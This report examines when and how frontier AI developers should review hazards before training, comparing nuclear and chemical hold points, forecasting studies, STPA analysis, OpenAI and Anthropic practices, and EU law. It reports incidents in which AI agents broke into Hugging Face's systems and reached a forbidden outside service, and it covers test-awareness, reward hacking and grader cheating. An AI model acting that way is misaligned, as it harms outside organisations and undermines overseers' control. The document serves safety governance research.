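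The researchers used engineering knowledge, patents and published papers to assign these changes to broader causes. They attributed roughly 30% of the increase in the building's cost from 1976 to 2017 to "process interference, safety", meaning the effect of safety inspectors and quality checks on construction work. Productivity also fell for more ordinary reasons. In a survey of six plants, workers blamed missing materials and tools for 27% of their unproductive time.

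This 30% figure measures interference on the building site, not the cost of reviews before construction. It depends on the researchers' judgement about what caused each change, and it comes from a building whose direct costs made up only 3–4% of the plant's total in 1976 and 1987. It also leaves out some of the cost of safety features. For example, Westinghouse made the steel shell of the AP1000 five times as thick as in the older design, mainly because it adopted a cooling system that needs less action from operators in an emergency, and a quicker permit would not have reduced the cost of that steel.

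### What the accident records can show

After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain began keeping better records of offshore oil and gas leaks. Operators reported more than 100 major or significant leaks a year around 2000. The number fell to 61 in 2008–09, then rose to 85 the next year. Safety cases may have contributed to the fall, but the leak database only began in October 1992, so there are no comparable figures from before the reforms. Inspection and equipment also changed over those years, and the offshore industry was shrinking. Many of the platforms were older than the reforms, so their leaks are weak evidence of what reviewing a new design prevents.

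The European Union's Seveso rules cover about 12,000 sites, and countries have reported a fairly steady total of roughly 30 major accidents a year. This doesn't show whether the rules work, because the accident rate might have risen without them. Europe also introduced its common reporting system along with the rules, so that system has no earlier counts for comparison.

In the United States, companies covered by EPA's accident rules reported about 1,500 accidents in the ten years to 2013, or about 150 a year. They reported 488 from 2016 to 2020, or about 98 a year. These figures rely on companies reporting their own accidents. Federal approval before construction can't explain the decline, because these companies don't need it. EPA's 2017 requirement to look for safer technology can't explain it either, because the agency withdrew the requirement before companies had to comply.

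States with their own rules offer a slightly better comparison. When EPA withdrew the requirement in 2019, it argued that accident records from New Jersey and Massachusetts, which already had similar rules, showed no clear benefit. But a single state has few accidents, and the states differ in their industries as well as their laws.

Major accidents are too rare for even a well-designed study to show whether reviews prevent them. Thirty accidents a year among 12,000 sites is one a year for every 400 sites. If a country reviewed 100 new plants before construction and followed them for ten years, it would expect about 2.5 major accidents at the average rate. If the reviews prevented half of them, it would expect 1.25, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers would learn more by counting the faults that reviewers find on paper and asking builders what it cost to fix them.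 Regulators already have some of this information in their correspondence with applicants.

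## What counts as building when the product is a trained AI model

American law treats pouring a reactor's foundations as construction, and anyone outside the site can see it happen. AI training has no equally visible first step, because a developer can begin a run in a data centre already in use for other work. Legislators who want a review before a company builds a model therefore have to decide which step counts as building.

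### Five places for a hold point

| Step | Can the design still change? | Are hazards from the model present? | Could an outsider tell that the step has begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the data centre | Yes, but the model may not have a design yet | No | Yes, from planning records or satellite pictures |
| Starting pretraining | Yes, including the data, the model's size and the security | Hardly any at first, more as the model improves | Only with access to the company's records or computers |
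| Starting RL | Partly. The tasks, the grader and the tools are still open | Yes, because the model may run code | Only with inside access |
| Internal deployment | Mostly just access and safeguards, unless the developer trains the model further | Yes | Only with inside access |
| Release | As for internal deployment | Yes, and many more people are exposed | Yes |

A permit for the data centre would be the easiest to enforce because a building that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide. But its owner may train dozens of models there and may not have designed any of them when construction starts. Reviewers could then examine the site's security and total computing power, but not the models. A developer could also avoid the permit by renting computers in someone else's data centre.

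The start of pretraining is the closest match to pouring a foundation. The developer can still change almost everything, and the model can't yet do anything useful or harmful because its weights are random numbers. But a company can make the starting point unclear by continuing to train an old model or by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. A rule would therefore have to count all the computation used to produce a model, including that used to train any earlier model it started from.

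By the start of RL, the developer has paid for pretraining and would lose that money by starting again. It can still choose the tasks, the grader and the tools, and decide whether the training computers connect to the outside world. Several RL runs can use the same pretrained model, so a hold point at the start of RL would apply more often than one at pretraining.

Internal deployment seldom has a clear beginning. One engineer tries the new model on a small job, and a month later a whole department depends on it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk assessment to models deployed externally, but only in some cases to internal use. External release is much easier to identify, but by then the hazards have been present for months.

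Pouring a reactor's first concrete passes all three tests in the table, because the design can still be changed, there is no fuel on site, and anyone can watch the work. None of the five AI steps passes all three. Outsiders can easily see the data centre and the release, but the data centre comes before there is a model to review, and the release comes after the hazards have appeared. A hold point at any of the three steps in between would need inspectors with access to the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes this kind of role for outside evaluators, who could check whether training tasks reward harmful behaviour and whether set-up mistakes undermine the safeguards.

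### Two incidents before release

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The test included an unreleased OpenAI model. METR, a research group that investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in it. OpenAI tightened the restrictions on its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI later said it had started the run on 28 August.

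On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run gained access to an outside chatbot service that it was not supposed to reach. OpenAI stopped the run and then, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools.

A check at release would have come too late to prevent either incident. The July attack also exposes a problem with relying on testing, because it happened during the kind of test companies use to judge whether a model is safe to release. A hacking test for a capable model is itself hazardous and needs its own review.

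A hold point at the start of RL could miss such a test, since the company might not call the test training. It would be safer to tie the hold point to the model's ability to affect other computers. A developer would then need permission before first letting a new model run code, whether it called the work training, testing or internal use.

Both incidents show that harm can come before a model is released, but not how often it does, because they happened at one company within about ten weeks. The September incident is also better evidence of a failed barrier than of serious damage.

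### What a developer can know before training

A review before training requires people to identify the hazards of a model that doesn't exist yet. They can clearly do this for some hazards. The developer knows where its data comes from, which tools it will give the model, who can copy the weights, how the computers connect to the internet and how much computation it will use. Reviewers can find weak protection for the weights, or a training environment with an open connection, without knowing how capable the model will be.

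Judging how much these faults matter requires some idea of the model's abilities. Few people would bother to steal the weights of a weak model, and an agent that can't program is unlikely to break into anything. The rest of the premise therefore depends on forecasts of those abilities.

#### Forecasting abilities

Developers use formulas called scaling laws to forecast the results of a large training run from smaller ones. These work well for overall loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. But individual abilities can change abruptly and break the trend, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models.

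*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to measure how often the trend holds. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, larger models did worse, or scores rose and fell, jumped suddenly or showed no clear pattern.

Changes in the experiment could also alter the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The 39% figure covers only the tasks and models in a single earlier study, so it isn't an estimate of how often forecasts succeed for frontier models.

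*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports the more hopeful result that models with the same perplexity have the same abilities, even when those abilities were hard to predict in advance. During a training run, a developer could therefore use tests of an older model to estimate roughly what the new model will be able to do when it reaches the same perplexity. But this comparison stops working once the new model's perplexity falls below that of every earlier model, which is when a frontier developer most needs it. Lourie and colleagues also found that the link between perplexity and performance depends on which text researchers use to measure perplexity.

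Other researchers try to predict the best score that anyone could get from a given amount of pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from about 7,000 models and six tests. For each test, it fits a curve meant to lie above the scores of 98% of the models from one period, then checks the curve against models from the next.

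On four tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, newer models tended to score above the curve because the best attainable score kept rising.

These results are less useful for planning a frontier run than they look. Across all six tests, the curves were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that did not depend on computation, so knowing the amount of computation helped only modestly on this measure. Zhang and colleagues also tested each curve only within the range of computation that the earlier models had covered, but a developer planning a larger run than anyone has tried needs to know what happens beyond that range.

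*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares six forecasting methods on 38 past models. Some predict a test score directly from computation or release date, and others first predict a general measure of ability. All six forecast scores on existing tests, so they can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to test.

#### Forecasting from the first part of a run

Forecasters have more to work with once training has started. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and gave forecasters the first 20% of each one, along with its settings and code. Most of the forecasters were language models or statistical programs. They scored each forecast with

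skill = 1 − (forecast error ÷ error from repeating the last known value),

averaged over many runs. A skill of 0 is no better than assuming that nothing will change, and 1 is perfect. The best language model scored 0.66 on loss curves, so its typical error was about a third of the error from assuming no change. In RL, where the curve shows the reward that the model earns, the best score was only 0.43. No method could reliably identify in advance which runs would fail.

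Forecasts of loss curves had 39% less error when they drew on examples of related runs, so a company with a long, well-kept record of its own training has an advantage over an outside reviewer. But a reviewer would learn little about safety from even a perfect forecast of reward, because an agent that cheats the grader also earns a high reward.

#### Forecasting behaviour

Training can also change how a model tends to behave. Researchers have found that training on examples with one narrow flaw sometimes makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether forecasters can predict this from the training data. They trained 17 models on 32 sets of examples and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The forecasters had to predict which kinds would increase.

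Leading AI models did poorly when simply asked to forecast whether misbehaviour would increase. Chen and colleagues scored them by how often they ranked a case in which misbehaviour increased above one in which it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A method that scored 0.80 had an AI system read the training data and rate how strongly it encouraged misbehaviour, then used a simple formula to combine the ratings with how common each problem was and how the model behaved before training.

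The better method was right about 70% of the time on a sample split equally between cases where misbehaviour increased and cases where it didn't. In the full test set, misbehaviour increased in only about 22% of cases. If the method is 70% accurate on both kinds, then out of 100 cases it would catch about 15 of the 22 bad ones, miss 7, and raise about 23 false alarms. A developer could use it to choose which data to inspect, but couldn't treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the data is safe.

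The experiment also covered only training on sample answers, not reinforcement learning, and measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. Removing suspicious examples from real training data usually improved the models' answers to those questions, but in a test of open-ended conversations it had little advantage over keeping all the data.

Some behaviour appears only as training proceeds. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that during RL on OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere. The finished model may also show no trace of a problem that testers could have seen halfway through training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, measurements taken during training have predicted later reward hacking with a score of 0.82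 on the scale Chen and colleagues used. Nobody can take those measurements before the run begins.

Forecasts made before training can therefore help a developer decide how strong its barriers should be and when to test the model, but they can't replace the tests. A permit could allow for this by listing the open questions and when the developer must answer them, as American permits for unfinished reactor designs do.

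### Searching for hazards among people and machines

A HAZOP works through a plant one section at a time, which suits pipes and valves better than a training run. Many of the hazards in a run come from how people, software and company rules affect each other. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), whose handbook Nancy Leveson co-wrote, is a method for finding such hazards. It covers accidents in which a part fails and those in which every part works "as designed", in the words of *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026).

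Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. They take each instruction in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. Somebody might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too short a time.
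4. They work out why each of these might happen.

Mylius applied the method to an AI agent that helps with research inside a company and might leak secret code. One instruction in the diagram was the safety team's order to shut the agent down. The team could fail to shut it down during a leak, shut it down when nothing had leaked, act too late, or keep it off longer than necessary.

He then asked why the team might act too late. In one scenario, the team notices the leak, but managers want to finish an important project first and the security staff have no authority to overrule them. The alarm and the off switch both work, so engineers who looked only for broken parts would miss this danger. The remedy is to give the security staff that authority, which no improvement to the model could replace.

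Other researchers had already outlined a safety case for the same agent, and STPA found causes that their outline didn't cover. This is only modest evidence for the method, because the researchers hadn't meant the outline to be complete, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Google itself estimates that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but the service was not a frontier model.

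Dividing the work into small steps also makes it easier to give some of them to a language model, which Mylius sees as a way to save experts' time. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI tool that does this work. The hazards it finds include reports issued with unresolved errors and false system descriptions that mislead the tool. A developer that uses such a tool therefore has to analyse it as well as the training run.

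### An entry for an invented run

Suppose that a company plans a new model. Its last one took 6.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the new one will take 10²⁷. The company will pretrain the model and then use RL to teach it to repair software. One entry in its hazard record might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model is better at breaking into computers than the company forecast |
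| Cause | Pretraining produces an ability that smaller runs didn't show |
| Consequence | During RL or testing, agents break into another organisation's systems |
| Safeguard | The training computers have no internet connection, and the barriers around them are strong enough for a model well above the forecast |
| Stop condition | If the model scores above the forecast range in a hacking test, pretraining stops, and RL may not begin |
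| Owner | Ruth Adeyemi, head of training, who can stop the run without anyone's agreement |

The stop condition is the most useful line because the company writes it before knowing the result. If the company waited until the model had scored too high, it would be deciding after spending most of the money, possibly with a competitor close behind.

The STPA questions reveal several weaknesses in the entry. If the test misses the ability, Adeyemi might not stop the run. A model fresh from pretraining is often bad at using tools, so testers may have to train a copy further to see what it can do. She might also stop the run because of one lucky score. If so, the testers can repeat the test while the run is paused. She might get the result too late. Or the company might restart the run before anyone has strengthened the barriers, so the entry should also require someone outside the training team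 to agree to the restart.

#### How often to test

The entry doesn't say when the tests should happen. The new run uses

10²⁷ ÷ (6.25 × 10²⁵) = 16

times as much computation as the last model. If the company tests after every fourfold increase, it tests at

6.25 × 10²⁵, 2.5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP,

which leaves two intervals. If it tests after every doubling, it tests at

6.25 × 10²⁵, 1.25 × 10²⁶, 2.5 × 10²⁶, 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP,

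which leaves four. Multiples are a sensible basis for the schedule because loss tends to fall by a similar proportion each time computation doubles.

Tests spaced by equal multiples of computation get further apart in time. Suppose the run lasts 100 days at a steady 10²⁵ FLOP a day and passes the computation used for the old model on day 6. With fourfold steps, the next test is on day 25 and the last is at the end of the run, on day 100, so three quarters of the training happens between those two tests. With doublings, the longest gap is from day 50 to day 100. The company could shorten that gap by also testing every ten days in the second half of the run.

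A slow test reduces the benefit. If the test on day 50 takes ten days and training continues in the meantime, the model will have had 20% more computation than the version tested by the time the result arrives. The company can pause the run during each test, which costs money, or set the limit low enough to allow for the delay.

Counting FLOP is a poor way to schedule tests during reinforcement learning, because a change in the tasks or tools can matter more than the amount of computation. Testing the model before giving it each new kind of tool would make more sense.

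### Whether AI safety cases start too late

A developer would use entries like this one to support a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, the 2024 proposal by Marie Buhl and four colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, divides a case into four parts. The scope describes the system and how people will use it. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a chance below 1 in 10 million a year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The evidence is tests and other facts, and the arguments are the reasons for concluding from that evidence that the objectives have been met.

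Buhl and colleagues mention that a company could use a safety case to decide whether to begin a training run, but their main example is deployment. They expect developers to argue in early safety cases that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, using tests of dangerous abilities as evidence. A developer can't make this argument properly before training, because it can only forecast the test results.

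Feakins and colleagues think that work on AI safety cases has taken the name from older industries but too little of their practice. They mainly object that this work focuses on the finished model. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the tests are only part of the evidence. In much of the AI work, a developer instead concludes that a model is safe because tests at the end of development found nothing wrong.

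Under the paper's proposal, developers would first identify hazards and try to remove them. If they couldn't remove a hazard, they would reduce its likelihood or severity, and a "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. They would record each step in a hazard log. The paper also criticises the arguments in some published outlines. In one, researchers cite evidence and conclude that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough.

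Supporters of safety cases point to their decades of use in nuclear power and aviation, but that experience is relevant only if AI developers adopt the methods used there. A company that tests a finished model and calls the results a safety case can't cite that experience as support.

Buhl and colleagues could reply that their proposal already covers much of this. Under it, a developer starts the safety case during design, uses it to choose safeguards such as filtering the training data, and updates it after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but call it brief, so their criticism applies more strongly to researchers who write only about deployment. Buhl and colleagues could add that they let developers choose their own methods because a fixed set would soon be out of date. Feakins and colleagues would probably answer that a developer can keep this freedom and still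 record its hazards and name a risk owner.

A harder objection is that AI developers can't predict the results of design decisions the way engine makers can. An engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave, but a developer who removes certain documents from the training data has to test the model to find out what it can't do. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the numerical methods used in older industries may not work for frontier AI. Their example of a safety argument has "X%" in place of the measured effects of data filtering and other safeguards, so it shows how to arrange the evidence but not that enough of it exists.

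Buhl and colleagues are right to give tests a large role in release decisions, because tests are a much more reliable guide to a model's behaviour than reading the training data. Feakins and colleagues have the stronger point about the stage before training, because the developer has no new model to test and so depends much more on a hazard log with named owners.

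## What AI developers write before a training run

Two AI companies have begun to write something like a hazard log. OpenAI has published guidelines for a safety document to accompany reinforcement learning (RL), and Anthropic says it assesses the risks of training and using models inside the company. Other large developers mostly promise to test models they have already trained.

Nearly everything known about these practices comes from the companies themselves. Outside researchers have examined what went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026, but they have confirmed much less about what the company has changed since.

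### The document OpenAI wants for reinforcement learning

OpenAI published its guidelines on 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent in one of its training runs reached an outside chatbot. They are recommendations and treat a full safety case as an aspiration. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, that OpenAI was already introducing them internally. The Indian Express points out that they cover only reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore follow all of them and still begin pretraining, or release a model, without writing anything.

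The document has to cover three categories of safeguard: alignment training (teaching the model to behave as its developers intend), containment (limiting what it can reach) and monitoring (watching what it does). 卜's report describes roughly this procedure:

1. The training team prepares the safety case.
2. Somebody else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
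3. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If anyone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, the company must have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once.

The last step is a form of change control. A chemical company has to reassess its plant when it changes something, but under OpenAI's guidelines, a developer would also have to act when it learns something new about a run, even if nobody has changed the run.

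IT之家, a Chinese technology site, adds that developers should be able to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone. If a company had used the model to write training data or score another model's answers, it would need to undo the effects, much as a carmaker recalls every car with a faulty part.

In its own text, OpenAI asks for the documentation before a run continues, while 卜 reports that the duty also applies before a run starts. The difference matters for a new run because, if a team may write the case after training begins, reviewers will read it when the company has already spent money on the run.

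Nancy Leveson's objection to safety cases applies to a document organized by safeguard, because its writers may not look for dangers that none of the safeguards addresses. Feakins and colleagues want a hazard log, which would start from the dangers instead. OpenAI's dissent report partly makes up for this gap, because its writer's job is to find what the training team missed.

### Three reviewers with a veto each

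The reviewers include the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each has a veto, and under OpenAI's guidelines one reviewer's signature can't replace another's. This prevents what happened at Morton Thiokol before the Challenger launch, when the company found a more willing manager to sign. But all three reviewers are employees, and the company can replace them.

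Several vetoes work best if the reviewers look for different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three would spot a serious flaw half the time. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them spots it is

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.875,

or 87.5%. If all three rely on the same summary and miss the same things, the chance stays at 50%. Vetoes also stop some sound runs. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them, three independent reviewers together refuse about 14%.

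The guidelines also make the senior managers in charge of a run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. IT之家 lists the head of research and the research vice president as examples. The same person could therefore be responsible for a run and also be one of its reviewers. This does little harm when each reviewer has a veto, because the other two can still refuse, but it leaves at most two independent reviewers.

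The head of safety may not be fully independent of research either. Since a reorganisation in July 2026, OpenAI's safety teams have reported to a vice president of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The company's chief research officer defended the change as a way to give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. That helps a review influence a design, but it also means that a safety manager who vetoes a run may have to explain the veto to an executive who wanted the run to go ahead.

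#### Whether employees will write a frank dissent

A dissent report is useful only if its author feels free to criticise colleagues. Around the start of October, within about a week of publishing the guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety case programme. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they allege OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information.

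In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They have an obvious interest in the dispute, and outsiders can't tell from the public statements who is right. But if employees don't know which disagreements could get them fired, the company will get weaker dissent reports, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

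### Reviews between stages

In its account of 18 November, OpenAI describes a second set of reviews, which apply when a model moves from research to internal deployment and from there to outside users. At each stage the company judges whether its combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. These reviews partly fill the gap the RL guidelines leave around deployment. None of them comes before pretraining, because that happens within the research stage.

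The oversight is also looser than in the RL guidelines. OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The company can therefore choose which decisions the group sees. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* also lets the company's leadership reject the group's recommendations. The group is in a similar position to the reactor committee whose doubts didn't stop Fermi 1.

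OpenAI's 2025 framework already covered models still in development. If a model in training reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, OpenAI requires safeguards even if it never plans to release the model. But the rule applies only after someone has measured the ability, so it can't hold back a run that hasn't started.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with new models, left the company in 2026 and argued that it was not careful enough. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his view that developers need the redundancy and slow planning of nuclear plants. He knew from his job how OpenAI prepared its launches, but he was describing those rather than the new training reviews.

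### Whether OpenAI really holds its runs

A hold point has little value if it never delays a run. OpenAI says it stopped or delayed training twice between July and October 2026.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller runs and tests to gather evidence that the model would behave well. This is the closest the company has come to a pre-construction review, because it held back a run that hadn't begun and explained what kind of evidence it wanted. But OpenAI left the decision about when the evidence was good enough to itself.

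The post acknowledges that the new security work brought great expense and delay. OpenAI estimates that when it monitors a model, the monitoring adds about 20% to the computation the model uses to produce output (inference). OpenAI would have to pay for this safeguard even if nobody reviewed a document.

The September pause came after the chatbot incident. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The affected run should have stopped automatically, but staff had to shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI admitted there was confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. A written stop condition with a named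 owner is meant to prevent such confusion.

OpenAI has since widened its safety case requirement. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. The requirement covers tests as well as training, which closes the gap left by a hold point at the start of RL. It would therefore apply to an exercise like the one in which agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

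Both pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will stop training after something goes wrong. They are weaker evidence that its reviewers would reject a run because of a flaw in the written plan, since an incident prompted each pause. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any run that a reviewer vetoed before it caused trouble, though such a veto might never become public.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

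Anthropic told the press in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next frontier models from November to January. The National reports that Anthropic wants the time to improve its security and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

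Anthropic's delay is the clearest recent case of a frontier developer holding back pretraining. The company has not yet spent the money for the run and can still change the whole plan. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which would make it a better example of planning ahead than either of OpenAI's pauses. But Anthropic sets the standard, judges its own progress and decides when to start.

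Anthropic also says it now prepares risk assessments for internal training and use, and is trying a 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps with research on its successors. A model that does such research might write the code that trains the next model, so a fault in the first could affect the second. The wait gives testers time to find the fault first. It is short compared with the similar wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei, in the same essay, asked Congress to impose on all developers.

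A fixed wait also differs from an ordinary hold point because it can end before anyone has good evidence. If the only test likely to reveal a fault takes three weeks, a 14-day wait will end before the result arrives, so someone needs the authority to extend it.

#### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, used to commit it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

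Anthropic still chose to wait in November after dropping its earlier commitment, but that delay doesn't restore the commitment. Under the earlier policy, outsiders could have compared the company's conduct with a condition it had written in advance. Now they learn of a delay when Anthropic chooses to announce one. The November delay also doesn't show whether Anthropic would wait if a competitor were about to overtake it, the situation the February change addressed.

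These are all Anthropic's own statements. The company had listed its shares on Nasdaq less than two weeks before the announcement, and American securities law penalises companies that mislead investors about important facts. This legal exposure makes the announced delay somewhat more believable than ordinary publicity, but it doesn't independently confirm the delay or show how good the risk assessments were.

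### The other large developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of 12 companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All 12 include some form of accountability. Most describe dangerous levels of ability and compare test results with them, so a company's duties begin when a model reaches one of those levels in a test. An earlier edition covering three companies found that they typically tested models during training and before and after deployment, and that their policies set conditions for halting development. None of these provisions requires a company to finish a document before training starts.

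Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", test results that warn of a dangerous ability. When a model reaches one, internal councils review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the web forum LessWrong. In September 2025 the company extended its safety case reviews beyond public releases to some large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Its earliest formal review therefore seems to come after a model exists.

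Meta's 2025 framework describes exercises in which staff and outside experts imagine how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta said it would stop developing a model that made such a catastrophe possible if it couldn't reduce the risk. xAI's framework from the same year focuses on test scores that a model should meet before release, and assigns named risks to "risk owners". Either company may have changed its practice since then.

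None of the 12 developers on METR's list is Chinese. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect their data and be more open, but did not promise a review before training. Some may carry out such reviews without publishing anything about them, as could any of the American companies.

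The table compares the developers' stated practices. "Unclear" means that the company has made no clear public commitment on the point.

| Developer | Before which step | Who writes | Who reviews | Who can refuse | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, RL guidelines | Starting or continuing a frontier RL run | Training team, with a dissent report by someone else | Research leader, head of safety, chief scientist | Each reviewer | Findings on serious incidents; some documents, for chosen assessors |
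| OpenAI, stage reviews | Internal use, then release | Unclear | Sometimes the Safety Advisory Group, with a board committee overseeing | Company leadership | Safety reports at launch |
| Anthropic | Internal training and use; a 14-day wait before a model helps research its successors | Company staff | Unclear for the new assessments | Company leadership | Announcements and published risk reports |
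| Google DeepMind | Release and some internal deployments | Unclear | Internal safety councils | The councils, for response plans | Published framework and model reports |
| Meta (2025) | Release, with a promise to stop development in extreme cases | Unclear | Senior managers | Senior managers | Published framework |
| xAI (2025) | Release | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Published framework |
| Chinese signatories (2024) | Mainly release | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Text of the commitments |

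In every row where a person or body clearly has the power to refuse, they are part of the company. OpenAI's guidelines have the most detailed answers, but they apply to a later stage of training than the one Anthropic has delayed.

### What outsiders can check

Under its guidelines, OpenAI should show safety cases to internal overseers such as the board committee and give auditors enough access to check them, but the public would see less. The company promises to publish what it learns from serious incidents, and in September it set deadlines of six working days for simple cases and 12 for ones that need a minor investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. An incident report can show that a safety case was wrong, but only after the run has gone badly.

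OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four outside organisations, each for a limited task. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests of trained models, and OpenAI says it will show Transluce some of its safety case documentation. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

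These assessments could provide the first independent evidence about how OpenAI's safeguards work in training. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. He notes that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. An assessor could therefore find that a model behaved well in a run without learning whether anyone read the dissent report before the run began.

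OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally, for which outside evidence is scarcest because nobody else can test them.

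If California's lawsuit against OpenAI goes forward, a court could order the company to hand over internal records, including its safety cases and the objections to them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The state has yet to prove these claims.

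## What the law requires before AI training, and what is proposed

No law in force in Europe or the United States requires a developer to get permission before starting a training run. The closest requirement is to notify the European Commission, and the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. Several proposals from 2026 would go further, and a few would let the government stop a run.

### What binds today

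The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computers for a large training run well in advance, so they usually know before the run begins. The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, but it doesn't have to list hazards.

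The Act also requires a document, much like a design account, that covers the model's architecture, main design choices, training data and computation. The developer must keep it up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, but the Act doesn't require it before training starts. These duties apply to companies that put models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

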